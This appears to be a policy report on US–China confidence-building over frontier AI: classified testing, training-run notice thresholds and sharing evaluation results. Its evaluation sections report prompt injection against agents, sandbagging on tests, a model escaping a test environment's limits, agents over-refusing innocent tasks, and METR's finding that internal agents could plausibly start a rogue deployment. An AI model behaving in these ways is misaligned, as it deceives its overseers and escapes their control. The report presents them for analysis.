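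Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes keeping the tests classified but using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. Outside assessment would probably catch technical errors, but the centres work under Defense Department contracts, so a foreign government would have little reason to consider them independent.

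Federal testers have meanwhile told the public less. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to keep publishing the NIST centre's research after reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing by November and had no permanent leader. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

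### Models that companies use only internally

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The order's access period applies only when a developer plans to release a model to others, so the government may not see these internal models. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, calls this a loophole. The institute estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It adds that the June controls named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign employees could have used a more capable successor. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model.

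The institute offers three options:

- Officials could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include internal models.
- The president could require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a model matches or exceeds the company's previous best on the classified tests.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including test scores, the computing power devoted to running them and known security weaknesses.

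The trigger in the second option is sensible because a company could not avoid it by promising never to release the model. But the order does not authorize compulsory review, so the president would need another legal basis. The option could also create a new target for spies if agencies kept copies of the weights. Officials could reduce that risk by testing the model on the company's computers. Defense One notes that government "access" can mean using a service that the company controls. The reports in the third option would contain no weights, but a thief would learn from them which company was worth attacking. Officials would also have to trust the company's figures or check a sample of them.

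The government has since taken a small step towards learning about internal models. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits their operators have set. The practices cover unreleased systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies in September to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The agencies ask companies to report such incidents and near-misses to the government, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. These reports would reveal failures, but not the capabilities of internal models that had stayed within their limits.

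### What a foreign government can learn

A foreign government can read the order and buy access to many released models, but it cannot see the tests, the threshold or the models under review. An announcement that a model had passed would be much less informative than a warhead count under New START, which Russian inspectors could check.

American allies are uneasy about this too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act. The Act gives officials published legal powers to request information and evaluate models, whereas officials under the American order use criteria that outsiders cannot see. RUSI also warns that the June suspension showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, which may push them towards building their own or relying on open Chinese models. According to Axios' *White House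 plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House had not made clear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, and Britain did not answer questions about it.

Chinese officials have a further reason for suspicion, since the agency in charge of the threshold also spies on China. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using a Mythos model experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that testing whether a model is dangerous also helps the NSA choose which models to use against foreign networks. A high score might then lead to wider use by American intelligence rather than more restraint.

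A statement by three US agencies on December 2 shows how little a partial disclosure can prove. The National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American companies had reported AI discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems but concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Withholding the names may protect systems that engineers have not yet fixed. But a foreign bank can't tell from the statement whether its own encryption is affected, and its government knows that the NSA might benefit from keeping quiet.

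The NSA could offer some reassurance without disclosing its current tests. It could publish old questions once software makers had fixed the flaws those questions involved, along with the scores of models already on the market. Foreign specialists could then run the same questions on those models and check whether the NSA had reported the scores honestly. They would still know nothing about unreleased models, but they would have some evidence about whether to believe the agency's next claim.

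## Advance notice of large training runs

Under the American order of June 2026, officials test a model when it is nearly ready for release. Notice of a training run would reach them months earlier, before anyone knew what the model could do. A rule requiring such notice therefore needs a trigger that developers can measure in advance, usually computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), explains that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn about those only after training, so they use computing power as a proxy. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2. A high threshold affects few companies. Belfield expected only a handful to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once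 or twice a year.

### The American reporting order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train the largest models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

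Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report each quarter on what they had just done and what they planned for the next six months. This would have given officials early warning of most large runs, but a company that decided on a 90-day run just after filing could have almost finished it before the next report was due. The proposal also covered only clusters with network connections of at least 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), while the order had set the threshold at 100.

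AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarizes a November 2024 copy of the rule, which was then still a proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers for a very large training run with potential uses in hacking. If a Chinese company had rented American chips for such a run, the US government would have learned about it by monitoring a rival rather than by exchanging information with the Chinese government.

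### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before a run begins whether it will cross the threshold. The notice must include evidence that the model meets the threshold, though the developer may argue that the model is safe enough not to be classified as a systemic risk.

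This duty has applied since August 2025 to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. No other existing law comes closer to requiring notice across borders, because these companies must report to a foreign authority. But the Commission must protect business secrets, and the Act does not require it to tell the American and Chinese governments about training runs by each other's companies.

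California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but does not require notice before training. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to an unreleased model, but only after the developer had created it.

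The table compares these laws with two proposals in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Timing | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024, now defunct | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results | Commerce Department, in confidence |
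| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will | Evidence that the model meets the condition | European Commission |
| California's law | 10²⁶ | By release, with regular summaries on internal use | Risk assessments and safety measures | The public and a state office |
| MIRI's interim stage | For the two governments to agree | Before the run | Not specified | The other government |
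| MIRI's full agreement | 10²² to 10²⁴, with a ban above | Before the run | All training code and data, and the expected FLOP | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

### Passing a notice to a rival

Reporting a training run to one's own government does not reassure a rival, and may alarm it. The Commerce Department justified its 2024 proposal partly by arguing that the government had to ensure the American defence industry could use the most advanced models. A Chinese official reading that could reasonably conclude that the reports would help the Pentagon choose its next tools. Such reports become a confidence-building measure only when the government receiving them shares some of the information with the rival.

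American officials could not have freely shared the reports abroad under the 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department promised to keep them confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information is against the interest of national defence. If lawmakers want a future notification law to support diplomacy, they should specify from the start which details officials may share with other countries.

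Domestic reporting still has to come first, because a government cannot announce a run it does not know about. No federal rule has required American companies to report planned runs since Trump rescinded Biden's order, and compliance with the June 2026 order is voluntary. The US government therefore could not promise China notice of every large American run unless the companies agreed or it found a new legal basis for requiring reports.

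Belfield suggests that national notification rules could grow into compulsory risk assessments and eventually official approval of each run. An international agency would harmonize the national systems and monitor whether countries followed common safeguards. This would reveal less than direct notice because a rival would not get the details of every run, but the rival would have to trust the agency's assurance that the other government knew what its companies were training.

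### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines a possible six-stage path from the present to a full treaty. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Once a year, they would also exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, along with the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out model weights and algorithms. Neither country would have to limit the size of its training runs at this stage. MIRI calls the path hypothetical and does not recommend it as the only route.

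The full agreement is much stricter because MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require no report for runs below 10²². For runs in between, a government would have to send a report before training began and let the joint technical body's staff review all the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. It would share what it learned with both governments.

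These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make runs of the same size more capable. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap existing warships, as a precedent. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

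The draft combines this disclosure to inspectors with limits on research. Governments would restrict work that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips and methods of training outside monitored sites. They would control some of this work and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and both countries could place auditors inside high-risk organizations. MIRI thinks this is manageable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

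The research limits would reduce the number of valuable secrets that inspections could expose. Runs large enough to report could use only techniques from an approved list, so a Chinese inspector who read an American company's code should not find a new training method. But a company that wanted to use its own unpublished method would first have to submit it for approval, and either government could veto the list. Inspectors would also see the training data, and although they could not take storage devices away, they could remember what they had read.

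MIRI acknowledges that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead. Governments would accept those drawbacks only if they feared superintelligence more than they feared each other, and MIRI writes that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

### How quickly a large cluster passes the thresholds

A developer can estimate the size of a training run from its hardware and schedule:

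training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to that of Nvidia's H100. If utilization is 40 percent and the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

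The finished run would exceed every threshold in the laws and proposals above, but it would pass them at very different times.

| Threshold in FLOP | Time for the example cluster to reach it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | About 4 minutes | Reporting under MIRI's agreement |
| 10²⁴ | About 7 hours | MIRI's ban |
| 10²⁵ | About 3 days | EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | About 29 days | US order of 2023 and California's law |

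A developer using this cluster could pass the limit in MIRI's ban in a night, so an inspector who visited once a day could miss the entire violation. A notice filed after a run crossed the limit would also come too late. The draft therefore requires approval before training starts and continuous monitoring of large groups of chips.

Reports on hardware would provide earlier warning than reports on runs. The example cluster's peak speed is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the threshold at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster, so officials would have known about the machines before anyone used them. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of much smaller clusters, covering anything more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

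### A sample notice

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to share sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists details that companies could disclose to the public and their home governments before a run begins. The invented notice below uses five of Belfield's categories but is written for a rival government.

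| Field | Sample entry | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 1 to May 29 | When to expect a new model, and when its finished weights will be worth stealing |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The scale and approximate cost of the effort, and a rough guide to the model's capability |
| Location | One data centre in Texas with 100,000 chips | Where to look for confirmation, and what to spy on or sabotage |
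| Data | Text, code and images, with no biological sequences | Some evidence of the model's purpose, and perhaps ideas for its own training |
| Expected capability | Might pass the developer's danger threshold for cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons | Whether to prepare its defences, and perhaps a reason to speed up |

The rival could learn more from the fields together than from each one separately. It could divide the total FLOP by the length of the run to find the cluster's average speed, then compare this with the chips' peak speed. The result, 40 percent utilization, indicates how good the developer's engineers were. The rival could also estimate that the computing alone would cost about $430 million, since the run takes 216 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Companies often regard such figures as commercially sensitive. A notice could hide them by giving only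 a range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and would still warn the rival that an unusually large run was coming.

Belfield points out that the overlap between fields also helps readers catch mistakes. Developers plan training using "scaling laws", the observed relationships between computing power, data and performance. If a company announced a very large run but predicted a weak model, officials would have reason to ask why. However, a careful liar could invent consistent figures, so a rival would still need some way to check them against the real data centre.

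The data field is sensitive because companies pay for exclusive material and may fear copyright lawsuits over the rest. Even without the full list, a rival would get some reassurance from a statement that the developer was not training the model on biological sequences, although the rival could not easily verify that either.

Expected capability is the least reliable field in a notice. MIRI argues that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so even an honest developer could file a forecast that turned out badly wrong, and a rival might then suspect a lie. It would be safer for the developer to list the dangerous capabilities it plans to test for and promise an update if the model passes a threshold.

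Belfield also suggests disclosing how the developer will protect the run, how it will monitor the model during training, and who will test it. Security details would help spies and should not be shared with other countries. The names of outside testers are less sensitive, since companies usually publish them after training.

### Runs that escape the threshold

Compute thresholds become less useful as training methods improve. MIRI and Aschenbrenner both assume that these methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take little more than 10²⁴ in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to research that MIRI cites, the Transformer design alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

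If the United States and China agreed to announce training runs above a single threshold, the agreement would reveal less about whichever side used its chips more efficiently. DeepSeek built R1, China's best-known model, on V3, which used about a thirtieth of the computing power that would have required a report under Biden's order, and less than a third of the European threshold. If the two governments had agreed in 2024 to announce runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, China would not have had to announce the V3 run.

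Governments could keep changing the threshold, but they would first have to agree on its purpose. Belfield expects it to rise as developers build bigger clusters, so that the rules still cover only the few largest runs. MIRI expects that the threshold will need to be lowered, because it wants to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous capability with less compute. As a confidence-building measure, a rising threshold would at least inform each side of the other's biggest investments. But the DeepSeek example suggests that governments should add a second trigger, such as when a developer expects a new model to match its best existing one.

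Developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run through post-training, which is further training that often uses reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only the initial run would miss this work. California's law adds later training to the total, and MIRI's draft would ban any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, even on a model that predates the agreement. A developer could still stay under the limit by using distillation, or get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which involves no training. MIRI admits that controlling how people run existing models would require more intrusive measures.

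These gaps weaken the case for a ban more than the case for advance notice. A treaty banning dangerous training would fail if one dangerous run escaped it, but notices covering only the largest runs could still prevent some false alarms. Neither government, however, could treat the absence of a notice as proof that the other was doing nothing dangerous. Belfield accepts that his proposals depend on large runs remaining essential, and would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made such runs unnecessary.

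### Racing and sabotage

Notice of a huge run might frighten a rival into starting a bigger one. Belfield recognizes a commercial version of this problem, in which competitors change their plans to beat an announced date. The 2013 race model gives the worry some theoretical support, because two closely matched teams in the model can take more risks once they know each other's capabilities.

Secrecy could provoke the same reaction if the rival saw large data centres going up. Belfield adds that governments which learn about a powerful model only from a company's announcement may overreact and impose poorly judged restrictions. The length of notice also matters. Countries announce missile launches only a day or so ahead. With that little notice of a training run, a rival could not build a data centre in response, though it could redirect chips it already had. The six-month plans in Commerce's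 proposal would give it much more time to compete. A few days' notice and an approximate size would be a sensible compromise for a first agreement between rivals, though a government would have little time to object before training began.

A training run's location is useful to saboteurs and thieves as well as inspectors. MIRI replies that data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips are already hard to hide because of their size and power use. It thinks intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but is unsure about those with 1,000. Belfield notes that anyone can spot gas turbines and power connections in satellite images. On this evidence, naming the site in the sample notice would reveal little. But satellite images do not show which site is training the most important model or when the run will end, and an attacker would value both facts.

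For such risks, Belfield usually recommends publishing a limited version and giving the rest only to trusted parties, such as the company's own government. This does not help when the recipient is the government most likely to attack. The two countries could instead list their large data centres once a year, as MIRI's interim stage proposes, and leave the site out of each notice of a training run. The rival would then know where the chips were, but not which ones to target that month.

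START set a precedent when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in confidence. But many of the missiles sat in hardened silos, and a data centre is a much easier target. MIRI regards this vulnerability as partly useful, because other countries could disable a data centre if its owner broke the agreement. But a government that feared an unprovoked attack would have a reason to keep some of its chips off the list.

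## Sharing evaluation results across borders

Testers can measure a trained model's abilities, which its developer could only forecast before training. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

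The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took its present name and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The members have run three joint tests and have shared their methods much more freely than their findings about particular models.

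### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network (2024) called the pilot a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so no company had to grant the institutes special access. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

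The third exercise covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, though the testers used software that NIST's testing centre had written. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, France contributed tasks from an existing test, Singapore ran the models, and each institute graded the answers in one to three languages.

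Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful, such as retrieve another person's chat history. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated. A large closed model passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23 percent. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates had reached about 99 percent.

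These figures include failures other than dangerous behavior, such as refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Grading was also uncertain. Two other models acting as judges disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and the models were usually more lenient.

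Seah and colleagues identify the tested models only by letter. This was reasonable for an exercise meant to improve testing methods, and it probably made cooperation easier. But a foreign government that reads the report cannot connect any score to a product, so it learns how the members test but almost nothing about what any company has built.

### How much effort went into the test

British, European and Australian testers also measured how well two open-weight models, E and F, could hack. They used two public sets of puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They gave the models ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the scores.

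Repeated attempts mattered a good deal. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97 percent

A tester could honestly report a success rate of either 30 percent or 97 percent for the same model, depending on how many attempts the model gets. A bank that wants a reliable assistant cares about the lower figure, while a government worried about hackers cares about the higher one, because a hacker can usually try again.

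When the testers doubled Model E's allowance to five million tokens, it solved hardly any more Cybench tasks, even though it had previously run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. Neither model gained much beyond one million tokens. Taking away a tool or rewording the instructions also made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, worsened Model E's results but not Model F's.

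Some settings may therefore matter less than testers fear, at least for these two models. A more capable model might make better use of a large budget, so readers still need to know its budget to interpret its score.

Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The network's *Best Practice* (2026), its first guide for outside evaluators, warns that poor elicitation can badly misstate what a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another. The guide also warns that testers can tune their method so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability.

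A model may also hide its abilities by recognizing a test and performing worse than it could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists this behavior, called "sandbagging", as a research priority. In the network's third exercise, some agents remarked that they were in a simulation, although Seah and colleagues do not report that this lowered their scores. Because sandbagging is possible, a low score is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a high score, since a model that completes a dangerous task has at least shown that it can.

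Even a well-run test leaves some statistical doubt. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry department (ISED), testers who repeated the exercise with similar questions should expect a score between about 74 and 89 percent. Another model that scored 87 percent might therefore be no better.

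### Why the useful details are sensitive

A government that receives a reassuring evaluation score from a rival would want to know whether the test was hard, whether the tested model was the one in use, and whether the testers tried seriously to get the model to succeed. Answering any of these questions could reveal information the rival wants to keep secret.

| Detail | Why a rival needs it | What it could give away |
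|---|---|---|
| The questions and the grading | An easy test proves nothing | Instructions for weapons or cyberattacks, and material that developers could use to train models for the test |
| The model's version and settings | A developer can change a model after the test, or submit one with different safeguards | The existence and progress of an unreleased model, or the name of one that criminals could exploit |
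| The elicitation effort: prompts, tools, attempts and tokens | Weak effort produces a misleadingly low score | Techniques for getting dangerous help from the model, some of which also improve its ordinary work |

The elicitation effort is the most awkward of the three to share. A rival has little reason to believe a low score without this information, but the same information could help the rival get better performance from its own models.

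*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard document that would give readers the context behind an evaluation. A standard form would make omissions easier to notice, but somebody would still have to decide what to omit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers both need to keep some information from each other, and suggests that cryptography or special hardware might let them do so.

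### What the institutes give each other

The British and American institutes have the most to share, because they have long had direct access to leading developers. In November 2024 they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release the previous month. So they shared information about the model with each other before its release, but with everyone else only afterwards.

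In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends a similar division for the whole network. The two institutes would freely share testing standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute, and software such as Inspect, Britain's testing platform. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and results for models already on the market. They would normally withhold access to unreleased models, pre-release results, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and anything about weights or algorithmic secrets, though they might share some of this with one trusted ally.

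Her main reason is that the institutes depend on the companies' goodwill. A developer that no law compels to cooperate may stop submitting models if its test results reach a competitor. She also warns that leaked results could point rivals towards research they had not thought promising. Both are arguments for caution among friendly governments, and they apply more strongly to China. But the information she would share most freely, such as definitions and standards, does little to show whether a particular model is dangerous.

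She also suggests that openness by Britain and America could serve as a confidence-building measure within the network. This is plausible for a member such as Kenya, which has no frontier developer and otherwise has to trust the larger members. It does much less for relations with rivals, because they are outside the network.

The network has not settled how much its members should publish. After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported agreement that others should be able to repeat a test, but listed what to share as an open question. The Canadian institute has since proposed maximum transparency as the default, with three levels of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted governments and institutes more, and the developer the full findings, including the model's weaknesses. The institute also recommends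 keeping a large part of every test set private.

### Three versions of a biological test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading American developers, has worked out levels of disclosure for biology in more detail. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by how much it might help someone make a biological weapon or might draw attention to the possibility. The table applies these tiers to an invented test.

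| Tier | Who sees it | What the report might say |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | "We tested whether the March version of Model X could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It answered 62 percent of 200 questions correctly, against 48 percent for biology graduates. We rate the risk as high without safeguards and medium with them. Our questions may not reflect work in a real laboratory." |
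| Restricted | Trusted researchers, other developers and relevant government agencies | The full scenario that worries the testers, the stages of work where the model helped most, and how they used extra tools and training to improve its answers |
| Withheld | The developer and, where they need it, the evaluators and security agencies | The exact wording that defeats Model X's safeguards, the private questions and answers, and the biological data in its training |

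The Forum would let developers share a specific weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. For many categories of information, it says that sharing depends on the test result. For example, a report would normally name the model, but not if the test had exposed a serious weakness in an unreleased model.

A rival government would probably see only the public version. In this example, it would learn that Model X outperforms graduates at a worrying task and that its developer considers the safeguards adequate. It could not judge the safeguards, because the evidence about them is in the other two versions. The public report could therefore do more to alarm the rival than to reassure it.

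Many of the Forum's experts favoured publishing elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that a developer could instead publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours its testers spent. This is a good compromise for diplomacy too. A rival would have more reason to believe a low score if it knew that testers had spent 500 hours trying to get dangerous help rather than five, and it would not learn any of their techniques.

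Some experts also told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details are less hazardous if the claim is true. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish only an overall risk level. The rule is sensible for preventing misuse, but foreign analysts who know about it can treat a brief report as a warning that the model is dangerous.

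### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Companies can also let an outside group see private evidence and publish its own conclusions. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, did this on an unusual scale for its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

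A METR employee who ran the project described its difficulties on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR gathered much of the private information through a questionnaire, so it had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model would pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in "neuralese" (internal signals that people cannot read) instead of English. It could not ask a company to describe its whole training process, even though the answer might have revealed dangers nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

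Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything they had shared. This process took months, and until it was finished only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. In a related exercise, a METR tester worked inside a company to look for weaknesses, and he was the only person at METR with that access. For three weeks he could not give his manager any hint of how the work was going.

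Redaction affected the quality of the analysis as well as how much METR could publish. When the employees could finally consult more of their peers, the discussion raised many considerations and ways of framing the problem that the small group had missed. An error in the group's reasoning could have survived for months because the people most likely to notice it were not allowed to see the evidence.

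METR nevertheless found that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR did not claim that this had happened. The finding is more credible than a reassuring one would have been, because a company with control over redactions would be more tempted to remove bad news than good.

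METR could test the models itself, but for some facts in the report it had to rely on the companies' word. For example, all four companies told it that they did not use neuralese, which is a useful public commitment but not an independent finding. A Chinese official would also have to trust METR, an American organization that works with the companies' permission.

METR had made changes easier to follow in another review. In May it published an original and an updated version of its assessment of part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) included an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions, and promised a further update if changes to Anthropic's final text affected METR's opinion. Readers could see how METR's view had developed, even if they could not see all of the evidence. A report for a rival government could do the same and also list the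 subjects on which the company had removed information, so that the rival would know where the gaps were.

### China outside the network

China has been building its own testing system. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started work on a state-led safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. Regulators have also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026). If China and the network develop separate tests, a Chinese developer's pass mark will mean little in London or Washington until somebody compares the tests.

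China is unlikely to join the network for now because of diplomatic competition. It founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, and the organisation had 38 members a month later. At the time, the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

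Foreign governments can test many Chinese models without Beijing's help, because Chinese companies often publish the weights. In September 2025 NIST's testing centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. Agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The British institute has tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Standard reported that the model got around the limits of the institute's test environment in August 2026.

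These tests give Western governments real information, but they do not build much confidence among Chinese officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek findings to warn against relying on foreign AI, so they could easily dismiss the results as advertising for American companies. Researchers in China can at least download the same models and repeat any tests that use public questions.

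Chinese officials have no similar way to examine the leading American models, because the developers keep the weights private and restrict access from China. They have to rely on what American companies and agencies choose to publish, and some of the newest American cyber tests are classified. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical computer systems, but he had no independent way to measure the threat.

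Experts from the two sides already work together on less sensitive questions. Bengio and colleagues' list of research priorities came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, as well as from Anthropic, OpenAI and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. They took part as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers.

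The Singapore Consensus, like participants in the 2023 workshop, says that rivals can cooperate on safety. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information, and suggests that AI developers could share risk thresholds and some evaluation methods. The comparison is fairly good for methods but weaker for results, because a developer that reports a high hacking score may be revealing a new weapon, which an aircraft maker reporting a faulty part normally is not.

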